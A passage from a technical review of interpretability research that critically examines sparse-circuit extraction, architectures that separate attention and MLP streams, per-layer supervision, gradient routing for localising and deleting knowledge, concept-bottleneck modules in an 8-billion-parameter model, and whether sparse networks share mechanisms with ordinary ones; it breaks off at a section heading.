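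Drori's way of disabling nodes is another reason not to apply the four findings directly to OpenAI's circuits. Drori set disabled nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. Using averages would also have required about 100 nodes for pronouns, a lot for such a simple task. In the first comment under the post, someone apparently on the OpenAI team writes that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite" about which method gives smaller circuits. The commenter calls the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning "very crisp" and does not dispute the main conclusion.

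Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not pass *causal scrubbing*, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value on another, randomly drawn input. They argued that replacing these nodes with their averages was good enough, because putting a network into an abnormal state should usually harm its performance and so make circuits look worse than they are. That is reasonable for abnormal states chosen at random, but the mask search selects for the rare ones that improve performance. Their check that circuits are necessary does not settle the matter either, because it shows that the nodes in a circuit matter, while Drori's attention example fails because of nodes that were left out.

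Another commenter on Drori's post reports similar cheating with a different method. A search that can disable any nodes can choose important ones whose effects cancel. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to disable, so as to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that depends on such a cancellation would then fail.

Zhang's image study suggests that simpler repairs help somewhat. Zhang trained masks to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, limited the rescaling, and compared circuits only when they matched their models equally well. With these controls, the pruned classifiers' circuits were slightly larger than the dense classifier's, using 15.6 to 15.9 per cent of nodes compared with 15.0 per cent. Without the limit on rescaling, the pruned classifiers' circuits could look smaller.

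The repaired method also passed a test that an invented circuit should fail. Zhang removed 70 per cent of the dense classifier's weights without retraining it, then restored only the removed weights in the circuit for one class. For the class "American alligator", the removal cut accuracy from 92 to 48 per cent, and restoring the circuit's weights brought it back to 92. Across 100 classes, with one of two pruning methods, restoring the circuit's weights recovered 93 per cent of the lost accuracy. Restoring the same number of weights outside the circuit recovered at most 42 per cent.

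These classifiers were pruned after training, so they do not show what happens in a model trained to be sparse. Zhang suspects this matters because sparse training can organise a computation around the few connections available, while later pruning only removes connections from a computation organised without that limit.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, provide some evidence from sparse transformers trained to predict steps of short logical proofs. The models have about 416 million weights, with up to 90 per cent fixed at zero. A compound task, such as proving "(p and q) or r", includes a simple one, such as proving "p and q". The circuit for the compound task contained components found in neither of the circuits for the simple tasks. Disabling these extra components in a sparse model lowered accuracy on compound proofs but largely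 preserved it on simple ones. Separate parts should behave this way, but without the same test on a dense model, we can't attribute the result to sparsity.

### Explaining weights one at a time

A test that needs no mask avoids most of these problems. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single weight to zero, left the rest of the model intact, and recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one rule says that a weight in OpenAI's sparse model matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

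To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only there − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed − normal loss).

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.340 to 2.350, and keeping it only where the rule applies gives 2.341. The recovery is 1 − 0.001/0.010 = 0.9. The reverse test keeps the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule recovers at least 75 per cent of the effect, the reverse test recovers at most 25 per cent, and the rule applies to no more than half of the text.

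| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Ten samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the sampled nonzero MLP weights. To pass the strict test, a weight must have a reliably high average score over ten new text samples. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An earlier abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, as in the middle column.

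Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. On the strict test, the share of interpretable weights is about six times as high in the sparse model as in the other. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the order of the four models.

Part of the gap arises because single weights in a dense model rarely have much effect, which leaves little for a rule to explain. This makes sparse models easier to read weight by weight, but dense models may still be explainable in terms of larger units. Most of the rules identify only one token or its immediate neighbour, and they describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. On the strict test, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no such rule.

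### The same task in other words

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M use different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. Since nobody can list every phrasing, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task.

One might expect sparsity to help, because a model with few connections has little room for several versions of one algorithm. Wu and colleagues tested this in OpenAI's sparse models on two of the Python tasks, closing a string and telling "else" from "elif". They scored connections by their estimated effect on the output, without learning masks, and measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 50 overlap by 50/150, or a third.

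The sparse models still used different circuits for different wordings of the same task. Overlap between wordings rose substantially as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between the two unrelated tasks also rose, to about the level found between different wordings of the string task. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the extra overlap meant that the model had merged several versions of one algorithm or that it was reusing the same few neurons for unrelated purposes. If it was reusing neurons, a sparser model would have smaller circuits, but their parts would be harder to change one at a time.

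## Can architecture or gradient masking give each component its own job?

When designers only limit the number of weights, training still determines what the remaining weights do. Some designers also fix which components can write to which parts of the network, which training examples can change a given part, or which quantities the output must be computed from. Each rule guarantees that certain claims about the network hold regardless of training, but these are usually much narrower than the claim that a component has a particular job.

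### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

In an ordinary transformer, attention heads and MLPs all write to one residual stream. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split this stream into two parts, x = x_t + x_e. The token stream x_t starts as the *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents each input token, and only attention writes to it. The context stream x_e starts at zero, and only MLPs write to it. Each layer computes

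x_t ← x_t + Attention(look at x_t + x_e, copy from x_t)

x_e ← x_e + MLP(x_t + x_e).

A head therefore uses both streams to decide where to look, but copies content only from the token stream.

A second set of rules controls how heads exchange content. Each head has its own slice of the stream, and all slices are the same size. Suppose two heads have slices that hold (a, b) and (c, d).

- With *dense* mixing, as in an ordinary transformer, a head can receive any combination of all four numbers.
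- With *Kronecker* mixing, it receives a weighted sum of whole slices, such as (a + 2c, b + 2d), with one weight for each pair of heads.
- With *independent* mixing, it can recombine its own numbers, for example into (a + 2b, 3a − b), but receives nothing from the other head.

Independent mixing can turn (a, b) into (b, a) and Kronecker mixing cannot, so these rules do not quite form the ladder that Kerce and Fox present, in which each looser rule can do everything the stricter ones can. Kronecker mixing is appealing because a person can read it. With eight heads and a stream of 512 numbers, a dense matrix has 262,144 weights, while a Kronecker matrix has 64, which form a table of how much each head passes to each other head.

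| Mixing in attention | Mixing in MLPs | Validation loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These models are tiny, with 29 million parameters according to the abstract and about 23 million according to the description of the experiments. They were trained on grade-school teaching material. Expressing the rise in loss as a percentage also makes the drop in performance look smaller than it is. An absolute rise of 0.06 means the model gives the right token about 6 per cent less probability on average, and a rise of 0.20 means about 18 per cent less.

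The baseline in the table already has two streams. In a separate comparison using Kronecker mixing, the loss was 2.58 with one stream and 2.67 with two, so splitting the stream raises the loss by about 3 per cent. If this increase simply adds to those in the table, the total is about 6 per cent for Kronecker mixing and 11 per cent for full independence.

The wiring guarantees that no MLP can write to the token stream. With independent mixing, changing one head's slice of the token stream also cannot change any other slice of that stream, provided the attention patterns are held fixed. This condition is needed because queries and keys use dense mixing on every rung and read both streams, so a change to any slice can otherwise alter where every head attends. MLPs also read both streams, so information crosses between the streams in every layer.

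The experimental evidence that the two streams do different jobs is weak so far. Deleting the token stream from a trained model raised the loss by 36 per cent, and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. Kerce and Fox interpret this difference as confirming that the streams are separate. But the token stream contains the input itself, so deleting it would do more damage whether or not the streams had distinct functions. Replacing the token stream with the embeddings of random tokens raised the loss by 28 per cent, which is less than deleting it did, although Kerce and Fox describe the replacement as worse.

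### Freezing the token stream

A companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), separates the streams further. The token stream keeps its initial value in every layer, and both attention and MLPs write to the context stream. Kerce and Fox call this design *late fusion* because the model adds the two streams only at the end, to make its prediction.

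Freezing one stream gives attention weights a clear meaning. In an ordinary transformer, the stream at the word "Mary" may hold information about many other words by the fourth layer, so a head that attends to "Mary" could be copying information about any of them. In the late-fusion model, heads copy directly from the frozen stream, so a head's output is exactly a weighted average of its slice of the original embeddings, with the attention weights as the weights. The architecture guarantees this for every input, so no experiment is needed to confirm it. The weights don't explain why a head attends to a particular word, because they are computed from both streams in every layer. In that sense, the streams are fused from the first layer.

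Kerce and Fox trained four models on simple stories.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 22.2 million | 1.811 | |
| Frozen stream, dense mixing | 21.2 million | 1.840 | 1.6% |
| Late fusion (independent attention, dense MLPs) | 18.5 million | 1.906 | 5.2% |
| Frozen stream, everything independent | 13.4 million | 2.102 | 16.0% |

Some of the rise may simply reflect the smaller number of parameters.

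To test whether heads had separate jobs, they used texts such as "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it." The model should link "it" to the key whichever object comes first. They measured how much more attention went from "it" to the tool (the key) than to the container (the box), then disabled the heads whose attention depended most on word order. If separate heads handle word order and meaning, attention should still favor the tool.

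They report the change in this preference as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. It was −0.158 for late fusion, −0.298 for the standard transformer and −0.672 for the fully independent model. The abstract compares late fusion with the fully independent model, which it calls a baseline, and this suggests a fourfold advantage. The advantage over the standard transformer is less than twofold.

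On Kerce and Fox's own measure, the late-fusion model's ability to process meaning had almost disappeared after the intervention, though they describe it as intact. Its preference for the tool was already tiny, at 0.0058, and it fell to 0.0008, a loss of 86 per cent. The fully independent model's preference fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068, a loss of 66 per cent.

The late-fusion model's best head for pronouns attended most to the right word in 48.3 per cent of cases, compared with 46.9 per cent for the standard transformer's best head. The models differ more clearly in the location of their good heads, which are close together in two layers of the late-fusion model but scattered in the standard transformer. This makes the late-fusion model's good heads easier to find, but each may still do several things.

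### Asking every layer for a prediction

The wiring can also stay the same while the loss changes. An ordinary transformer makes one prediction, after its last layer, so the loss does not reward an early layer for being useful by itself. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, converts the stream into a prediction after every layer and penalises the errors of each. With ℓ numbering the six layers and CE the cross-entropy, the loss is

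loss = CE(layer 6) + 0.1 × Σ over ℓ = 1 to 5 of (ℓ/6) × CE(layer ℓ).

The five extra terms together have a quarter of the weight of the final one. They train each layer directly to improve the prediction, in the hope that it will not leave the work to later layers or duplicate it. There would then be less redundancy to mask the effect of an ablation.

Each extra prediction requires a score for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which takes about 11 times as many multiplications as running one of this small model's layers. Going by the model's dimensions, per-layer supervision roughly quadruples the compute per token during training. The extra predictions would take a much smaller share of the compute in a large model, and they aren't needed after training.

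Kerce trained two networks with the same frozen token stream and the same gates on their attention heads, one with per-layer supervision and one without. Kerce then disabled pairs of heads in the last layer. Kerce labelled one pair "entity" heads, because they attend to people and things, and another "anchor" heads, because they attend to grammatical landmarks. The table shows the percentage change in the probability of the right answer.

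| Task | Cases | Heads disabled | With supervision | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a word's capital letter | 8 | Entity | −11.4 | −2.1 | 5.4 |
| Matching a pronoun's gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.7 |
| Pronouns that need world knowledge | 50 | Entity | +1.15 | +0.05 | 23 |

The comparison with an otherwise identical network is a strength that many experiments on imposed structure lack. But the main claim, that per-layer supervision makes ablation effects 5 to 23 times larger, should be heavily discounted.

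The ratio of 23 comes from dividing 1.15 by 0.05. Both numbers are positive, so disabling the heads slightly helped. But neither is distinguishable from zero (the 95 per cent intervals are −0.38 to 3.12 and −0.12 to 0.23), so their ratio means very little. The spread is better evidence from this task, because individual answers moved much more in the supervised network (a standard deviation of 6.32 compared with 0.63). The other two ratios are based on 8 and 16 cases. For capital letters, the paper's table gives −11.4 and −2.1, but a chart in the same paper gives −2.7 and −0.7, which would make the ratio about 4.

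Another problem is that Kerce disabled heads in the same positions in both networks, but the same function need not end up in the same place in two networks trained separately. The chart suggests that it did not. In the unsupervised network, disabling the "entity" pair lowered the probability of the right gender by 3.3 per cent, more than disabling either pair did in the supervised network. So the unsupervised network was not compensating for all damage, and its heads may have had other jobs.

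Kerce attributes the small effects of disabling heads in the unsupervised network to self-repair. But these heads are in the last layer, so only that layer's MLP and the final rescaling could compensate for their loss. It seems more likely that other components were already supplying the same information, or that these heads contributed little to the tasks.

If the larger effects are real, they would show that the supervised network has less redundancy. That is useful to anyone interpreting an ablation, but it isn't enough for autonomy. The blended adder described earlier has no redundancy, yet neither of its units has its own job. To show separate jobs, an ablation has to damage one ability and spare the others.

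Kerce's chart contains some evidence of this kind. In the supervised network, disabling the entity heads lowered the capital-letter score by 2.7 per cent and the gender score by only 0.2 per cent, while disabling the anchor heads lowered the gender score by 2.0 per cent. When Kerce scaled the entity heads' attention from zero to one and a half times its normal strength, the capital-letter score rose smoothly, over about four times the range seen in the other network. I think this pattern is more informative than the ratios, but with so few cases it only justifies a larger test. The two networks have the same wiring, so the wiring does not guarantee the pattern.

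### Letting chosen examples train chosen weights

*Gradient routing* acts on the training signal. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block or rescale the gradient on its way back through the network, with a different mask for different examples. For an activation v and a training example i, the routed gradient is

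g_i(v) = Σ over units u that read v of α_i(v, u) × g_i(u) × ∂u/∂v.

Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks that path for that example. In code, a designer replaces an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a),

where m is the mask and "stop" passes on a number but no gradient. If a is 5 and m is 0, the value is still 5, so the network's output does not change, but the gradient through that unit is zero. The additional computation is negligible.

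Gradient masking controls which examples shape a region of the network, but it doesn't determine what the network uses that region for. When a unit's mask is 0 for an example, the example's gradient can't pass back through the unit to change the weights that feed it. The example can still change the unit's outgoing weights, and the unit remains active on every kind of input.

In an experiment with handwritten digits, gradient masking alone did not give each component its own job. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress an image into 32 numbers and rebuild it. They masked gradients so that the digits 0 to 4 trained only the first 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the last 16. A new decoder, trained to rebuild all the digits from the last 16 numbers, had an error of 0.08 on 5 to 9 and 0.32 on 0 to 4, so the split had worked. But this training also included penalties, chiefly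 one on the size of the 32 numbers. Without penalties, and with a separate decoder for each group of digits, the errors were 0.08 and 0.09, so features learned only from 5 to 9 were enough to rebuild 0 to 4 almost as well. Penalties without masks did not produce a split either, with an error of 0.13 on both groups.

### Deleting a region of a language model

The largest experiment used a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After training, they deleted those neurons. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary web text, then trained it on two examples of hazardous biology text to see how easily the knowledge would return. The last column shows the lowest loss on biology text during that final stage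 and the corresponding loss on web text.

| Text | Loss before | Neurons deleted | After repair and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same, leaving out the 20 tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The final column is encouraging because the loss on biology remained 0.18 above its starting point, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. Leaving out the 20 tokens hardly changed this, so the deleted neurons must have held something broader than those words. Still, a rise of 0.18 means the model gives the right token only about 17 per cent less probability, so it is far from having forgotten the subject.

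The middle column is less encouraging. Deleting the neurons immediately raised the loss on both kinds of text, by 1.69 on biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. If the region had been autonomous, the rest of the model would have kept working as before, but it needed retraining first. That may not matter for removing dangerous knowledge, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what a region does by disabling it.

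Cloud and colleagues use the term *absorption* for when a region takes in more than the designer assigns to it. In another model, they routed the single token "California" to one number in the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that number included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los". They propose that once the region contains a useful feature, the network also uses it on related examples, which reduces the error on those examples and leaves little pressure to learn the same feature elsewhere.

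Absorption makes the method useful when labels are incomplete. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of trees and forests from a 28-million-parameter model of children's stories. With only some of the relevant stories labelled, deleting the routed neurons removed more of this knowledge than retraining from scratch without the labelled stories. Deleting the same neurons in a control model trained without routing had almost no effect, so the routing was responsible for the removal.

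For the tokens most specific to forest stories, however, Cloud and colleagues used a mask of −0.75 on the original neurons. A negative mask reverses the gradient, so it pushes those neurons towards worse predictions rather than just excluding them from the update. They worried that this reversal, and not localisation, might explain the result. Preliminary measurements suggested otherwise, because the loss also rose on forest-story tokens that they had not routed.

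The main drawback is lower accuracy. Loss on the other stories grew with the amount of data routed, and in one sample, a girl's friends "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy". Splitting the representation of a 100-category image classifier in two also reduced its accuracy considerably. Results depend heavily on which data the designer routes, where, and how strongly. Cloud and colleagues expect that giving many concepts their own regions would lead to high loss.

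Modules came closest to autonomy in a much simpler setting. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and routing trained one module for each destination. With only the diamond module in use, the agent still moved sensibly and headed for the diamond, even on grids where the trainers could not have seen which square it reached. With labels for 5 per cent of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. But the two destinations are easy to pursue separately, and Cloud and colleagues warn that a more complex agent may not behave coherently after a module is removed.

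### Passing the output through named concepts

The designs so far give components separate places to write or learn, but researchers must then find out what each one represents. A *concept module* instead starts with a name for what each component represents. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company Guide Labs built into Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model learns to fill in several masked tokens at a time.

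The module sits between the last layer and the output. It takes the final state h at each position and writes it as a sum of three parts:

h = Σ k_i K_i + Σ u_j U_j + ε.

Each K_i is a learned direction for one of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, such as Mediterranean cuisine, and k_i is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly that concept is present. The U_j are directions for a much larger set of concepts that have no labels, and ε is the residual, whatever remains. The score of a token is a linear function of h, so it divides in the same way. If W_y is the list of output weights for token y,

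logit of y = Σ k_i (K_i · W_y) + Σ u_j (U_j · W_y) + ε · W_y.

To train the labelled part, Guide Labs had another model go through more than a trillion tokens of text and mark which concepts appear in each short passage. Additional losses train the unlabelled concepts to account for what the labelled ones miss, and discourage the two sets from carrying the same information. Training also drops the residual at random so that the model learns not to depend on it.

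The decomposition is exact, as Madsen and colleagues emphasise, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. The sum would be exact even if the concepts were random directions with random labels, so its exactness is not evidence for the decomposition. Evaluating the decomposition requires measuring how large the residual is, checking whether the labels are right, and testing what happens when someone changes a concept.

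### How much the concepts carry

In Steerling-8B, concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a logit, and the residual accounts for the rest. Extrapolating from smaller models had suggested that concepts would account for 91.5 per cent.

The 87.6 per cent includes the unlabelled concepts, so the share that a person can read is lower. The measure also adds the absolute values of the contributions. If the labelled concepts contribute +5, the unlabelled ones −4 and the residual +1, the logit is 2. The concepts then account for nine tenths of the measured total, even though the residual supplies half of the logit.

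A language model rated how well each concept's label fits the tokens that the concept promotes, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. A concept with a fitting label can still show *concept leakage*, which means that it carries information the label does not mention. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. To limit leakage, training often replaces the model's own concept values with the annotated ones, which cannot contain extra information. This happens less often towards the end of training, so leakage becomes possible again.

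### Whether edits do what they should

Some edits to a concept have a guaranteed effect. For example, if k_i is 0.8 and K_i · W_y is 2, setting k_i to zero lowers the logit of y by exactly 1.6, as long as the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputed the residual from its definition, the residual would cancel the change and the output would stay the same. No other design in this section allows such a precise prediction about a named quantity.

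The prediction covers one set of scores at one position. It doesn't extend to the text produced after many such changes, because each new token becomes input for the next step. For practical *steering*, Madsen and colleagues instead add a multiple of the concept's direction to the model's state in every layer from a chosen one onward. The change then passes through attention and MLPs before it reaches the module, so the exact sum no longer predicts the result, and only an experiment can show whether the text changes as intended.

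Their method for suppressing a concept subtracts only its positive contributions to token scores. Subtracting the full contribution lowers the scores of the tokens the concept promotes but raises the scores of those it opposes. When they did this to a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. This effect follows exactly from the equation, but a person reading the concept's label would not have predicted it.

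### The price at 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the average of similar-sized open models that had between 2 and 16 times as much training compute. This is by far the best performance of any model discussed here with structure imposed from the start of training. The models also differ in data, compute and training method, so the comparison does not isolate how much the module itself lowers performance.

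Smaller experiments compare matched models trained with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. However, the list of concepts is the same length at every model size, so the module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model and 4 per cent in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper. Even so, I see no sign in these results that the reduction in performance grows with model size.

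The tradeoff is small partly because the module constrains so little of the network. Everything before the module is a transformer of about 8 billion parameters whose parts are not assigned separate functions, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain the transformer's individual neurons or heads. A researcher can know how much the concept of Mediterranean cuisine raised the score of "olive" without knowing how the model identified the passage as being about food.

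## Do networks with imposed structure use the same mechanisms as ordinary ones?

Almost all networks in use are ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues hope to study sparse networks as *model organisms*, as biologists study fruit flies to learn about animals in general. This works only if the circuits in a sparse network also occur in ordinary ones.

How likely a network with imposed structure is to use the same mechanism as an ordinary one depends on the kind of structure. In interchange intervention training, the designer chooses the mechanism, so there is little reason to expect an ordinary network to have learned the same one. A network with a penalty or limit on its weights still learns its mechanism during training, so it is less clear whether that mechanism would differ from an ordinary network's.

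### Why the mechanisms might be the same

Two networks trained on the same data must solve the same problem, so if one solution is much better than the rest, or much easier for training to find, both should end up with it. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that transformers learn universal circuit motifs, small patterns of connection that recur in sparse and dense models of every size. Some neurons also recurred across separate training runs of GPT-2, an ordinary network, according to earlier work cited in *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on computer code.

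Superposition provides another reason. On one view, an ordinary network approximates a much larger sparse network, and fitting it into less space produces the interference weights described earlier. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, suggests that if researchers could identify and remove these weights, they might recover a sparse model whose weights reflect the real circuits. If so, training a sparse network from the start might produce similar circuits without the interference weights.

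### Why the constraint might change them

A constraint can change which solution training favours. Suppose a task has a compact solution with 10 connections and a loss of 0.11, and a diffuse one with 1,000 connections and a loss of 0.10. Ordinary training doesn't penalise connections, so it favours the diffuse solution. Adding a penalty of 0.0001 per connection brings the totals to 0.111 for the compact solution and 0.200 for the diffuse one, so training now favours the compact one. A perfect explanation of the network trained with the penalty would therefore show one way to do the task, but it could be wrong about how an ordinary network does it.

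In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained two four-layer transformers to add two-digit numbers and penalised one for every attention connection between tokens. Both gave the right sums. In the penalised network, each digit of the answer attends to the digits that are added to produce it, and the next layer attends to the carry only when there is one. The ordinary network spreads information about each token across all positions. The two may still do similar arithmetic in their MLPs, but studying only the penalised network would not have let anyone predict the ordinary network's attention patterns.

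### What earlier work on universality found

Researchers debated a version of this question before anyone trained weight-sparse transformers. The *universality hypothesis* is that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish a strong form, in which the same circuits appear every time, from a weak form, in which networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways.

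They trained small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. One such task is addition on a clock with n hours. A network can solve it by turning each number a into a rotation through the angle 2πka/n, where k is a whole number. Performing two rotations adds their angles, and each candidate answer c then gets the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. With k = 1, the wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, uncomfortably close to 1. With k = 5, it scores −0.87. A network can add up the scores for several values of k to make the right answer stand out, and many different selections work.

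Chughtai and colleagues report that their networks all used a generalised version of this method, which works for any finite group. But networks with different random starting points used different values for the equivalent of k, used different numbers of these values, and learned them in different orders. They conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality. Even weak universality may not hold, because later studies found that small networks trained on clock addition use several qualitatively different algorithms.

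*What, Where, and How* argues that universality is not a single yes-or-no question. In its experiments, the same programming languages shared the most circuitry in each model, but the amount they shared varied between models.

The networks in the 2023 experiments were all ordinary ones, yet they still differed in their details. A constraint adds another source of difference. On this evidence, a general method might carry over from a sparse network to a dense one, but a particular circuit is unlikely to.

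### An attack that carried over

The best evidence for transfer comes from the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted. The model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The circuit has three steps:

1. Each opening bracket writes a signal to the residual stream.
2. An early attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far, so its output is the average of that signal. The model uses this average as its measure of nesting depth.
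3. A later head compares the average with a cut-off. This head has an *attention sink*, a default place for its attention to go. A weak depth signal leaves the attention there, while a strong one draws it away and makes the head favour the double bracket.

An average is a poor substitute for a count because it also depends on the length of the text. If b of the n tokens are opening brackets, the signal is proportional to b/n. The table uses invented numbers and a cut-off of 0.07.

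| Text | b | n | b/n | Brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit, and the sparse model made both. The error on long lists also occurred in the full model, before pruning, and closely followed the fall in the depth signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

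Studying one network led to a surprising and correct prediction about others, which is what one would want from a model organism. The result is weaker evidence that the dense models average their brackets, because other mechanisms would fail in the same way. For example, a head might instead attend to one particular bracket, as the string-closing head attends to the opening quotation mark. With the invented numbers from that example, the bracket gets 94 per cent of the attention among 10 other tokens but only 43 per cent among 200, so long lists would weaken this head's signal too, even though it does no averaging. A dense model might also have learned that long nested lists are rare, or might handle unusual lengths badly.

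If half of the plausible alternatives would produce the same failure, seeing that failure should raise someone's confidence in a shared mechanism from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent. More detailed predictions would be stronger evidence. For example, when the number of other tokens doubles from 20 to 40, an average roughly halves, while the looking-up head's share falls only from 88 to 79 per cent. Adding text before the list would also be a useful test, because it should dilute an average but should not affect a model that has only learned that long lists are rare.

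Ordinary networks trained on a different bracket task offer some independent support. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types. The first attention layer also seems to spread its attention broadly to work out the nesting depth. The second layer then uses the depth to find the latest unmatched bracket, so only the first step resembles the sparse circuit. The resemblance may come from the architecture, since an attention head always outputs a weighted average and a transformer that counts by attention must use one.

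Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models have trouble with the same tokens. Their losses on individual tokens correlate about as strongly as those of two dense models with different random starting points. But some tokens, such as a newly invented variable name, are hard for any model to predict, so this is evidence of similar behaviour, not of similar mechanisms.

### Starting from an ordinary model

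Sparse and dense networks trained separately differ in many ways besides sparsity. In their main experiment, Draye and colleagues avoid some of this by starting from a finished ordinary model and training it further to use less attention. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every attention head. The gate opens with a probability that depends on the match between the query at one position and the key at the other, and a closed gate blocks all information between them. Training then aims to

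minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ.

The designer chooses τ, the highest acceptable loss. Training increases the pressure to close gates when the loss is below τ and reduces it when the loss is above τ.

| Model | Parameters | Loss before | Target loss | Attention connections left | Training time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
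| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets, so they assign the right token about 2 and 4 per cent less probability than before, respectively. This drop is far smaller than with weight sparsity, but the method leaves the MLPs as dense as they were.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of attention components that preserved 90 per cent of a model's preference for the right answer. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections. To copy a sequence of letters, for example, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version 9. Those nine show the pattern of *induction heads*, which are well known in ordinary transformers and copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same text.

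The circuits in the sparse GPT-2 differ from those in the original by more than the removal of unnecessary parts. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40 to 50 per cent. For individual attention connections, the overlap was only 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads.

The figure for heads is hard to judge because Draye and colleagues do not give a chance level. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 20 would overlap by about 14 per cent, and two random sets of 60 by about 42 per cent. The figure for connections may make the two models look more different than they are. Ordinary GPT-2 directs much of its attention to the first token of the text, apparently as a place to put unneeded attention. The sparse version almost stops doing this after the first few layers. If many of the strongest connections in the original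 go to the first token, losing them lowers the overlap without changing much of the computation.

Draye and colleagues don't see the low overlap as a failure, because they want training to reorganise the computation into simpler pathways rather than preserve the original circuits, which they consider too diffuse to interpret. That goal is reasonable for someone who plans to use the sparse model in place of the original, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the original. The sparse GPT-2 shows that nine heads can do most of the copying, but it doesn't show what the original did with 61. Some of those heads may be backups, which matter a great deal for predicting the effect of an ablation.

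### Counting shared parts

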